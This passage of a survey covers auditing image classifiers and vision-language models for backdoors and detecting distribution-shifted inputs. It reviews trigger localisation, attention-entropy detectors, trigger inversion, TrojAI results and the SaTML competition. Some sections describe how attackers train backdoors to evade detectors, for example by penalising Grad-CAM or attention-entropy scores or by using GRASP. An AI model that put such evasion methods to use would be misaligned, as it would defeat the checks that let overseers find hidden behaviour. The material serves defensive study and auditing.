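| German road signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian road signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

This is surprisingly good, given that the face network is a VGG-16 and Grad-CAM recovered only 39% of labels on that architecture in the 2020 study. The likely reason is that, for each task, Doan and colleagues chose the largest region that the system could remove and repaint without losing much accuracy on clean images. Lin and colleagues instead used the box the map suggested, and found that a few leftover trigger pixels could still cause the wrong prediction even when the box was nearly perfect. A defence can still work with a region much larger than the trigger, but such a region would be less useful to an auditor trying to identify the trigger.

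Both defences depend on the trigger being small and confined to one place or a few places. They cannot cut out a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. When Doan and colleagues enlarged a sticker on the German road signs to a quarter of the image, the attack still succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy on the repainted images fell to 80.61%. Chou and colleagues found that a large, partly transparent patch could escape detection and fool the network 90% of the time. They also expect problems with scattered triggers and with patches made for one specific image.

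These methods are also weaker against triggers that work only on certain classes. In one face-recognition backdoor, the trigger was meant to work for 50 of the 170 people. After cutting and repainting, the attack still succeeded 15.24% of the time, down from 97.95%. A paste test should also be less reliable here, because the trigger would have little effect on most of the images it was pasted onto.

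An attacker who knows about the defence could try to keep the trigger off the heat map. Doan and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty during training for any Grad-CAM response on triggered images. A weak penalty made little difference, but a strong one lowered the network's accuracy and the attack's success, and pushed the network's average confidence below 20%, which would look suspicious. The evidence is from one road-sign task, so it doesn't rule out a cleverer attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends such localisers as a quick first layer of defence, followed by closer inspection of whatever they flag.

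The paste test is useful in audits as well as in running systems, because an auditor can run it on stored inputs and inspect the regions it flags. Unlike an ordinary heat map, the test provides evidence that each flagged region changes predictions.

### Attention in transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional classifiers. Many current image models are vision transformers, and detectors for them often use attention weights instead of gradient maps. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, and each head's weights, which add up to 1, set how much information it takes from each patch of the image. The model already computes these weights, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. They show where a head takes information from, but not necessarily what determines the output.

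Triggers seem to attract attention. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) found this in text classifiers with backdoors. When the trigger word "entirely" was inserted into one review, an attention head that had attended to "brilliant" switched to the trigger, and the attribution scores shifted the same way.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, turned this into a detector for images. They take the weights $a_h$ that each head $h$ assigns to the patches when the model builds its summary of the image, and compute two scores for each layer:

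$$c = \text{average of } \cos(a_h, a_{h'}) \text{ over pairs of heads}, \qquad v = \mathrm{Var}_h\Big(-\sum_i a_{h,i}\log a_{h,i}\Big)$$

The first score measures how similarly the heads distribute their attention across patches. With two heads and four patches, the weights on a clean image might be $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.31. If a trigger in the last patch shifts both heads' weights to $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7)$, the cosine similarity is 1.

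The second score, the variance of attention entropy across heads, is for faint patterns that cover the whole image. These patterns make some heads spread their attention widely and others concentrate it on a few patches. Two heads with weights of $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ and $(0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$ have entropies of 1.39 and 0.17, which gives a variance of 0.37. In the clean example, both heads have equally concentrated attention, so the variance is zero.

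The detector takes the highest value of each score over all layers. It raises an alarm if either is more than three standard deviations above its average on 64 to 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated collection. Huang and colleagues tested it on two image classifiers (attacked with BadViT and TrojViT), on CLIP, which matches images with text (BadCLIP), and on LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images (BadVision):

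| Attack | Trigger | Caught by agreement alone | Caught by entropy alone | Caught by either | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | One small patch | 100% | 80.4% | 100% | 1.6% |
| TrojViT | Several small patches | 90.4% | 44.2% | 90.8% | 5.9% |
| BadCLIP | One small patch | 100% | 89.5% | 100% | 0.2% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 3.0% |

All five earlier detectors in the comparison had false-alarm rates of at least 9.7% on every one of these attacks. Agreement between heads missed the faint pattern completely, so it has the same weakness as the defences that cut out a region. The entropy score detects the pattern but doesn't give the auditor a single place to look. Huang and colleagues don't measure how well the attention maps outline a trigger, so their figures are for detecting affected images, not for locating the trigger within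 them.

The detector's false-alarm rate for BadCLIP was 0.2% when its thresholds were set on photographs of plants and animals, the best result from seven image collections. With 128 images from any of the other six, the rate was between 2.7% and 8.5%. The three-sigma rule gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per score only if the clean inputs resemble the images used to set the threshold. In the TrojViT test, where 500 of 10,000 images had a trigger, the detector caught 454 of them and wrongly flagged about 564 others, so more than half of its alarms were false.

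Huang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade their detector's scores, and argue that this destroys the attack. Penalising both scores did reduce BadCLIP's success rate to 15%. But when they penalised the entropy score for BadVision, detection fell to zero and the attack still worked 35% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The detector also can't catch backdoors that respond to natural features of an image instead of an added trigger.

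Whether attention reveals a trigger can depend on which layer is examined. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) examines models that list the objects in a picture and the relations between them. In the last layer of one model, the trigger region received 0.63% of the attention without the backdoor and 0.57% with it. In the layer before, its share rose from 0.44% without the backdoor to 15.3% with it. An auditor who looked only at the last layer, a common default, would have missed this increase.

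Attention can also reveal a backdoor when no trigger is present, again unlike the gated example. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect vision-language model with the official model it was fine-tuned from. It runs both models on 200 clean images and measures how widely the first layer of the language model spreads its attention over each image. The method flagged about 97% of 96 models with backdoors and none of 96 models fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. The signal was weaker when the attacker had poisoned little of the data. At a poisoning rate of 0.14%, the average score was 0.77, below the alarm threshold of 0.8, although that attack worked only 16% of the time. As with the caricatures, an alarm doesn't reveal what the trigger is.

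Attribution is still used in these newer models, often to follow up an alarm. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a model's internal activations, then traces each alarm to the part of the input that caused it. In tests on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, where the trigger was the word "image" or "images" in the text, this method identified the right word in 499 of 500 cases, and removing the word cancelled the alarm in 491. However, a single common word is easier to locate than a patch of pixels, and the attribution explains the detector's alarm rather than the model's answer.

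A high attribution score can mislead without a removal test of this kind. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models in which a trigger makes the model reply in French. Some late-layer features get high attribution scores because they help produce French words, but changing them does not control the backdoor. Similarly, a saliency map for an image model could highlight whatever normally supports the target class instead of the patch that triggered the prediction.

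## Finding a trigger without an image that contains it

Often the auditor has only the network and some clean images, whose saliency maps may not show the trigger. She then has to synthesise the trigger, usually with an optimiser that alters an image until the network gives the output she is worried about. This can be difficult even in principle. In the earlier two-pixel example, the extra term stays flat until the trigger is nearly complete, so it provides no gradient to an optimiser that starts from a dark image. Real backdoors often respond to an approximate trigger too, so the search may still succeed.

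### Twelve planted triggers

The main benchmark for this task comes from the 2023 study in which Casper and colleagues compared saliency maps with an edge detector. They planted the benchmark's 12 backdoors in their ResNet-50 by altering or relabelling a few of the training images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How the trigger appears | Success rate |
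|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley face, clownfish, green star, strawberry | A small picture pasted at a random position | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | The whole image redrawn in that texture | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | The object happens to be in the photograph | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles work on any image. Each of the others works on only one class, so a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but should have no effect on other photographs. The natural objects are probably the most realistic triggers, because the researchers changed only the labels. They relabelled some photographs that contained a fork as "cicada", and the network learned the association much as it would learn a spurious feature.

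Casper and colleagues tested nine ways of synthesising the triggers. They used each method to generate 100 images per trigger and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. They showed each method's images to a different group of 100 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group of 100 saw the images from all nine methods, making 1,000 participants in total.

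No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked in general for styles. The best method reached 49%, according to Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, a report on a later contest that used the same network. Some of those answers must have been lucky. If $r$ is the share of answers in which people recognised the trigger, and they guessed at random in the rest, then

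$$r + \frac{1-r}{8} = 0.49, \qquad r \approx 0.42$$

The group that saw all the images did best, but its lead was not statistically significant. Different methods succeeded on different triggers, and it was hard to predict which would work, so an auditor has some reason to run several.

An audit would be harder in two ways. Casper and colleagues gave every method the class that the trigger produces. For triggers that work only on images of one class, they also gave photographs of that class to the methods that alter photographs. An auditor who knew neither class would have to search 1,000 target classes, or 999,000 ordered pairs of classes, and notice which results look odd. The auditor would also have no list of eight options to choose from. Someone who sees an orange blob with white stripes may well pick "clownfish" from a list but be unable to name it unprompted.

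However, the participants could not test their guesses. An auditor who suspects that the trigger is a clownfish can run the paste test described earlier, so even a vague picture could be enough of a lead.

### Two ways to draw the target class

Four of the nine methods were feature visualisations. Two visualised the output unit of the target class, and two visualised units in the layer before it. In each pair, one used a Fourier description of the image and the other used a pattern-producing network (CPPN). Of the two that visualised the output unit, one was among the most helpful of the nine methods and the other was among the least helpful.

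An optimiser that adjusts pixels directly tends to produce high-frequency noise, which excites the unit but means nothing to a person. The Fourier version writes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts their strengths instead. Leaving out the constant term, the colour at position $u$ is

$$x(u) = \sum_{k} \frac{c_k}{|k|}\, e^{2\pi i\, k\cdot u}$$

where $k$ is the frequency of a wave and the optimiser adjusts the numbers $c_k$. Dividing by $|k|$ holds back the fine waves. In plain gradient ascent, a wave of ten times the frequency moves only a hundredth as far for the same slope, because the factor enters once in the gradient and again in the image. The formula can still describe any image. It only changes which images the optimiser reaches first.

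A CPPN is a small neural network $g_\theta$ that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour:

$$x(u) = g_\theta(u)$$

The optimiser adjusts the weights $\theta$ rather than the pixels. Nearby points have similar coordinates and tend to get similar colours, so the pictures consist mostly of smooth, connected shapes. Unlike the Fourier version, a small CPPN cannot produce most images.

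Casper and colleagues found that visualisations of the output unit were among the four best methods on average when made with the CPPN, but they found no compelling evidence of success with the Fourier description. They don't explain the difference. People may find it easier to match a few connected shapes to a star or a fish than to match a field of repeated texture, but nobody seems to have tested this. Since both kinds of visualisation came from the same unit of the same network, an unreadable one is weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to a trigger.

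Pictures of inner units were less helpful than pictures of the output unit. To choose the inner units, Casper and colleagues ran clean validation images through the network, doubled each unit's activation in turn, and kept the ten units whose doubling raised the target class's score most. They say these pictures helped less because a network usually recognises something like a trigger through a pattern across many units, and because looking at several units separately also brings in features that have little to do with the trigger.

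The selection rule may have made the trigger even harder to find, because it could miss a unit that responds mainly to the trigger. Doubling an activation $a$ that feeds the target class through a weight $w$ adds $wa$ to the class score, and on clean images such a unit's activation is close to zero. With $w = 3$ and $a = 0.01$, doubling it adds 0.03, while doubling the activation of an ordinary unit with $w = 0.5$ and $a = 1$ adds 0.5.

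### Why normal features hide the trigger

Visualising the output unit can obscure a trigger, because the class score also responds to the real class. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow entered the 2024 competition with Prototype Generation. This method optimises the pixels directly with few restrictions, so that the picture stays close to what the network has learned. They found that maximising the raw score favoured the class's strong natural features and obscured subtler ones such as triggers.

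Suppose, as an invented example, that filling a patch of 64 by 64 pixels (about 8% of a 224 by 224 image) with ordinary frog features adds 12 to the score for "bullfrog", and that a smiley face there adds 10. An optimiser that is free to draw anything will draw frog features there instead of the smiley face. But the smiley face would change the prediction on any photograph where the leading class is less than 10 points ahead of "bullfrog".

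Tagade and Rumbelow replaced the raw score with a cosine similarity and rewarded variety among the pictures. This helped, but normal features still dominated some results. Tagade and Rumbelow doubt the method would be practical for finding triggers on a large scale.

### Patches that change the prediction

The other five methods search for something that changes the network's prediction when added to a photograph of another class, which is closer to what a trigger does. An adversarial patch starts as random noise, and the optimiser adjusts it while pasting it at random positions on different photographs. TABOR also optimises a small region, and penalises large or scattered ones.

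Robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator. The optimiser adjusts the generator's internal activations instead of the patch itself, so the patch looks less like noise and more like an object. Casper and colleagues introduced a variant that fine-tunes the generator, which can then produce many patches quickly.

Their other new method, SNAFUE, returns real photographs. It synthesises patches with a generator and compares their activations in the network's second-to-last layer with those of 265,457 natural image patches. It takes the 300 closest matches, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class, and keeps the ten that best change the prediction. A person then only has to work out what the ten photographs have in common.

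SNAFUE, the two generator methods and the CPPN picture of the output unit were the best of the nine. TABOR was among the worst. Its designers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels but had trouble with larger ones, and it gave people little help even after Casper and colleagues retuned it for their triggers.

Restricting the search to a patch doesn't completely solve the problem of normal features, because the optimiser can still produce a small frog. Two of the 2024 entries therefore penalise patches that resemble the target class, but this could make them miss a trigger that does look like the target.

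### The 2024 competition

One of the competition's two parts required entrants to beat the 49% record on the 12 known triggers, again with 100 people answering eight-option questions. Jieun Yun and colleagues beat it with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the method that fine-tunes a generator.

The other part was closer to an audit. The network had four more backdoors, whose triggers the organisers had kept secret, and entrants could use any method to identify the triggers. Entrants knew the target classes and that each trigger was a natural object, but had no list of options.

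| Entry | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

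The column headings give the target class, with the trigger in brackets. Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, and two entries named all four triggers. This is impressive because the triggers were weak, changing the prediction only 18% to 40% of the time. Some of the wrong guesses look like normal features of the target, since a barrel is shaped like a drum and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag.

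TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, produces words instead of pictures. It is a version of TCAV, the concept-based method mentioned earlier, that needs only the name of a concept and no example images. Nicolson achieved this with CLIP, which represents words and images in a shared space. A trained linear layer converts CLIP's representation of a word $q$ into a direction $v_q$ among the suspect network's activations $a$. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the word is then

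$$\nabla_a S_c(a)\cdot v_q$$

This is how fast the class score rises as the activations move towards the concept. The highest values usually belong to normal features of the class, so TextCAVs also computes the sensitivity in an ordinary ImageNet network and ranks the words by the difference. For the class "drum", the numbers might look like this:

| Word | Suspect network | Clean network | Difference |
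|---|---|---|---|
| Drumstick | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Barrel | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Carrot | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.35 |

In these invented figures, "carrot" comes last in the suspect network's own ranking but first when the words are ranked by difference. Nicolson got the words by asking a language model for terms similar to each ImageNet class. Such a list would not include a trigger without an everyday name, but an auditor can try extra words with almost no extra effort.

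RFLA-Gen2 also uses a clean network, comparing its predictions with the suspect's. The two entries that named every trigger were therefore the two that compared the suspect with a clean network. Five entries are too few to prove that the comparison was the reason, but it directly addresses the problem of normal features. The auditor does need a suitable clean network, which should be easy to find for ImageNet and harder for a hospital's own classifier.

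In the competition report, Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can now help people find triggers that are patches or natural objects, but that style triggers are still hard to find. A style has no outline and covers the whole picture, so a small patch can show only a sample of it. They also suggest that style triggers may be too hard for untrained people to recognise.

### Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

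The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, which ran on hidden sets of clean and backdoored networks. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results. The AUROCs given here measure how well a detector distinguishes backdoored networks from clean ones.

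Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach. A basic version looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that turn clean images $x$ into a chosen class $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p\big),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The loss $\ell$ is high when the network $f$ doesn't predict $t$, and the last term keeps the mask small. The detector repeats this optimisation for every class. If most classes need a mask of about 60 pixels and one needs only 6, that class is probably a backdoor's target.

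In TrojAI's four image-classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, the best detectors of this kind had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. TABOR works on the same principle and did badly in the 2023 survey, but there people had to recognise the trigger, whereas TrojAI teams only had to tell whether a network had a backdoor. An unusually small mask can reveal a backdoor even if it looks like nothing in particular. The teams could also tune their detectors on sample networks that the programme released for each round.

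Searching over classes takes a lot of computing. In one object-detection round, existing detectors took about 50 hours per network, against a limit of 10 minutes. ODSCAN, which concentrates on the most promising pairs of classes and regions, needed a few hundred seconds. K-Arm saves time in image classifiers by giving more steps to the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest. The real target does not always stand out at the start. In one network, its mask stayed larger than those of many harmless classes until the fifth round of optimisation.

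### Reading the weights directly

TrojAI's other main approach never runs the network. The detector computes statistics of the weights, or uses the weights themselves, and passes them to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored networks. The best AUROCs that Reese and colleagues list for each approach show that neither was always better:

| Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
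| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Road signs, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The road-sign result came from a simple linear classifier, but the round supplied 288 networks to train it on. A hospital with one suspect network has no such training set. Weight analysis also became less accurate as networks grew, probably because a larger network can spread a backdoor over many small changes.

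Weights are also hard to compare across networks because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, so the same position in two weight lists can belong to units that do different things. Sorting each layer's weights by size raised the AUROC for networks trained from random starting points, from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that classify road signs. For the ResNets in the September 2022 round, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80. Those networks probably shared a pretrained starting point, so their units already lined up and sorting only discarded information.

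A weight-based detector gives the auditor a score but no trigger, though one variant can suggest which class to search first. If a trigger works on every image, the target class has to respond to a much wider range of features than other classes do, so its weights in the last layer tend to add up to an unusually large sum. An auditor could sum the weights for each of the 1,000 classes and start with the outlier. This wouldn't help with a trigger that works only on images from one class.

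Reese and colleagues warn that detectors easily overfit to the networks that teams used to develop them. Attackers can also adapt. One TrojAI team built an attack called GRASP, which changes how the network responds near the trigger so that a gradient-based search no longer finds it, while the backdoor still works.

For language models, a detector called BAIT searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. When a backdoored model has learned a fixed reply, supplying the reply's first token (a word or part of a word) makes the rest likely even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token as a starting point and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. This shows the auditor what the backdoor does, which may matter more than what triggers it. BAIT had an AUROC of 1.00 in its TrojAI round. But in a test on 12 models whose backdoors worked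 less reliably, the performance of the four best detectors from that round varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A search for triggers can also succeed on a clean network. When Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on ordinary ImageNet classes, pasting a cat onto an envelope could make the network classify it as a carton, and pasting young children onto a tandem bicycle changed the classification to tricycle. They tried 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. For all but one pair, at least one natural patch made the network misclassify at least one image. Finding a patch that changes a prediction is therefore not by itself evidence of a backdoor.

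Patches that work reliably between unrelated classes are much rarer. When the researchers tried to make a classifier label clothing as traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images. An auditor should therefore be more suspicious of a patch that makes a classifier assign most photographs to an unrelated class.

TrojAI's test team looked for the same problem in its clean networks. In most rounds, at least half of the teams' detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of them. In some rounds, the flagged networks had received stronger adversarial training than the other clean ones, but many networks with the same training did not have this problem.

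The team then optimised patches for the road-sign classifiers. When the patches were small and placed on the sign itself, like the planted triggers, only backdoored networks had a long tail of high success rates. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time and whose original class had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong class as that trigger, and most of them also looked like it. Without the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, success rates were similar in clean and backdoored networks.

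The test team concludes from this that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores, but the report's final chapter says that these weaknesses often led to false positives. The patch experiment doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't compare the clean networks that the detectors misjudged with those they judged correctly.

Ex-Ray, another detector from the programme, is designed to distinguish the two kinds of trigger. When a synthesised patch makes the model classify images of class A as class B, Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of units whose activations, when swapped between images of A and B, also swap the predictions. These units represent the normal difference between the classes. If the patch acts mostly through the same units, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this step improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 25% and of another by 17% to 41%.

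### Making the result readable

A reconstructed trigger often looks like coloured noise, even when it correctly reveals a backdoor. The TrojAI test team developed FEUD to turn such patches into something a person can recognise, and Hayden Moore and colleagues entered it in the 2024 competition. FEUD optimises a patch, generates a caption for it, and passes both to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch as a more natural picture.

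Reese and colleagues list the share of people who identified each trigger. These are five of the 12:

| Trigger | FEUD's caption, in short | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | A clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Fork | A fork on a plate | 85% |
| Strawberry | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Jaguar style | A dog in the grass with a toy | 13% |
| Apple | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |

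FEUD's average is 59% for patches, 63% for natural objects and 12.5% for styles, where guessing would also give 12.5%. Its average over all 12 triggers is 45%, which put it second among the entries. Only the winner beat the earlier record of 49%.

The failures could mislead an auditor. The jaguar style makes the network predict "vizsla", a breed of dog, so the dog in FEUD's caption is probably a normal feature of the target class. The diffusion model would then have made the wrong feature look more convincing. For the apple, people did worse than chance, which suggests that the pictures led them to choose another option.

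The test team also tried to isolate a trigger inside a language model with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features. They compared which features were active when the text contained the trigger word "playfully", the harmless word "talkative", or neither. The backdoored model differed from a clean one in several layers, but it also differed on harmless text, so the team could not conclude that any feature represented the trigger.

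The auditor still has to check her reading of a picture or caption from any of these methods. If FEUD draws a fork, she can collect photographs that contain forks and count how many the network calls cicadas. In the 2023 benchmark, the share would be about 31%, far higher than for an ordinary network. If the picture seemed to show a dog in the grass, the same test would rule that out as the trigger if photographs of other breeds kept their correct labels.

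## Detecting shifted inputs

Distribution shift can concern a single input or the data as a whole. The engineer with the knee X-rays might want to know whether one X-ray is unlike those her network was trained on, so that a radiologist can read it instead. She might also want to know whether the network will behave differently once the data change, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner. These questions need different tests, because an unfamiliar input doesn't always change what the network does, and the network's behaviour can change even when no single input looks odd.

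### Clothes explained by the wrong network

In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps look different when a network receives images from outside its training data. They took 190 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For each image, they compared the map from a network trained on Fashion-MNIST with maps from three other networks, trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. They measured SSIM and also rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The ranges cover the three comparisons:

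| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.57 to 0.70 | −0.002 to 0.001 |
| Gradient × input | 0.64 to 0.72 | −0.003 to 0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 to 0.70 | −0.003 to 0.002 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.49 to 0.55 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.08 to 0.51 |

The gradient maps looked moderately alike, but the rank orders of their pixels were unrelated. This can happen when maps share an outline but differ in sign, as the junco maps did. Suppose a picture has four pixels of shirt and two of background. One network gives the shirt pixels the values $(0.9, 0.9, -0.9, -0.9)$, another gives them $(0.9, -0.9, 0.9, -0.9)$, and both give the background zero. The rank correlation is 0, but if the software displays absolute values, both maps show the same bright shirt on a dark background.

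The figures for gradient × input suggest that something like this happened. That method assigns zero to a black background in any network, so if the pixels had been ranked by absolute value, the clothing would have outranked the background in both maps and the correlation would have been clearly positive. SSIM also gives high scores to patches that are dark in both maps, as it did with the hospital tag.

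Adebayo and colleagues conclude that inspecting such maps by eye can mislead. The map for a network trained on ImageNet may outline a shirt much as the map for one trained on clothing would, so the auditor cannot tell from the map that the input is unlike the training data. The predicted label is often more revealing, since a digit classifier can only label the shirt as a digit. In the paper's user study, the labels also made participants wary of a classifier that was given dog breeds it had not been trained on.

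The auditor can't use the rank correlation as a test either, because computing it requires a second network trained on the right data. If she had that network, she would presumably use it instead of the one she is auditing. The study also doesn't compare two networks both trained on Fashion-MNIST, whose maps might be just as uncorrelated because of training randomness.

### Turning gradients into a score

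An auditor can reduce the gradients to a single number instead of looking at a map, and flag inputs with unusual values. The usual baseline is the network's highest class probability, which requires no gradients. This probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar images, but networks can also be very confident about images unlike anything in their training data.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced a score called GradNorm. It measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make its prediction less committed. Let $p$ be the predicted probabilities for $C$ classes, $u$ the uniform distribution, which gives every class $1/C$, and $W$ the weights of the last layer. GradNorm is the sum of the absolute gradients of the divergence between $u$ and $p$:

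$$S(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\Vert\, p)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_1 = \Big(\sum_j |h_j|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac1C\big|\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the list of features that the last layer receives. The second form follows because the divergence changes at the rate $p_k - 1/C$ as the score of class $k$ rises, and that score changes at the rate $h_j$ as the weight on feature $j$ rises. The gradient for each weight is the product of these two rates, so the sum is the product of the size of the features and the distance of the prediction from uniform.

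Familiar images should have high values. For example, with three classes and probabilities of $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$, the second factor is 1.13. If the features add up to 10 for a familiar image and 6 for an unfamiliar one, the scores are 11.3 and 6.8. The highest probability is 0.9 for both images, so it would not distinguish them.

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on an ImageNet classifier, using photographs of plants and animals, scenes and textures whose categories are not in ImageNet. GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.793 for the classifier's highest class probability and 0.827 for Energy, a confidence score computed from all the class scores. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet photographs, GradNorm accepted 55% of the unfamiliar ones, and the highest probability accepted 77%. On a second architecture, DenseNet-121, GradNorm's AUROC was only slightly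 higher than Energy's (0.881 compared with 0.873).

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) argues that gradients have no special value for detecting shifted inputs. The formula for GradNorm uses only the features and the probabilities, so computing it doesn't require a backward pass. On tests with digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, the factor based on the probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.935 on its own, against 0.906 for GradNorm. On ImageNet, multiplying the size of the features by Energy gave 0.879, against 0.864 for GradNorm. GradNorm is therefore a confidence score multiplied by the size of the features, and it doesn't show an auditor which parts of the image mattered.

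### Scores from attribution gradients

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, stay closer to saliency maps. They take the gradient of a class score with respect to each cell of a network's internal feature maps, as Grad-CAM does. On familiar images, many of these gradients were exactly zero, while unfamiliar images produced far fewer zeros. One version of their method, GAIA-Z, measures the share of non-zero gradients in each feature map and combines the shares:

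$$\epsilon_{k} = \frac{\#\{(i,j) : \partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij} \neq 0\}}{\text{number of cells}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}$$

Suppose there are two feature maps of four cells each. If a familiar image has one non-zero gradient in the first map and two in the second, the shares are 0.25 and 0.5, and the score is 0.56. If an unfamiliar image has four in the first and three in the second, the shares are 1 and 0.75, and the score is 1.25. In practice, the sum covers the feature maps of several layers.

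The other version, GAIA-A, averages the gradient over each feature map, because these averages were more extreme on unfamiliar images. It divides the size of each average by the square root of a similar average taken at the last layer, then combines the results in the same way. The table gives average AUROCs for ResNet-34 networks on the two CIFAR datasets and a larger ResNet on ImageNet. ASH, a competing method, discards the weaker activations in a layer and rescales the rest.

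| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.895 | 0.743 | 0.793 |
| Energy | 0.922 | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| GradNorm | 0.714 | 0.605 | 0.863 |
| ASH | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.934 |
| GAIA-Z | 0.993 | 0.949 | 0.869 |
| GAIA-A | 0.975 | 0.864 | 0.919 |

GAIA did very well on CIFAR. ASH was slightly better on ImageNet, though Chen and colleagues note that it needed careful tuning there, while GAIA needs none. GAIA-A's ImageNet result also depends on combining gradients from all 1,000 classes. When the researchers used only the predicted class, as an ordinary saliency map does, the average fell to 0.781, just below the average for the network's highest class probability. This is fairly direct evidence that the saliency map an auditor would normally look at is no better at detecting shifted inputs than the network's own confidence.

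Chen and colleagues also report that GAIA performs worse on vision transformers, which they say is because existing attribution methods are hard to apply to these models.

### Comparisons on common terms

Results like these depend on the network and the unfamiliar images used. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.995 in tests by Igoe and colleagues and 0.761 in tests by Chen and colleagues.

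Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. They divided the unfamiliar images into a near group, which is hard to distinguish from the training data, and an easier far group. They also left out resized pictures from two popular collections, LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because visible artefacts make them trivial to detect. GAIA's CIFAR tests used images from both collections, so some of its success there may be due to such artefacts. GAIA itself was not in the comparison, but GradNorm was:

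| Training data | GradNorm, near | Highest probability, near | GradNorm, far | Highest probability, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

GradNorm beat the simple score only on far images with the full ImageNet, the setting most like the one in which Huang and colleagues introduced it. No method in the comparison was best in every setting. All of them also had trouble accepting altered images of familiar classes, such as a blurred dog, while still flagging new classes. This matters for the engineer because a new scanner changes how every X-ray looks without adding a new disease.

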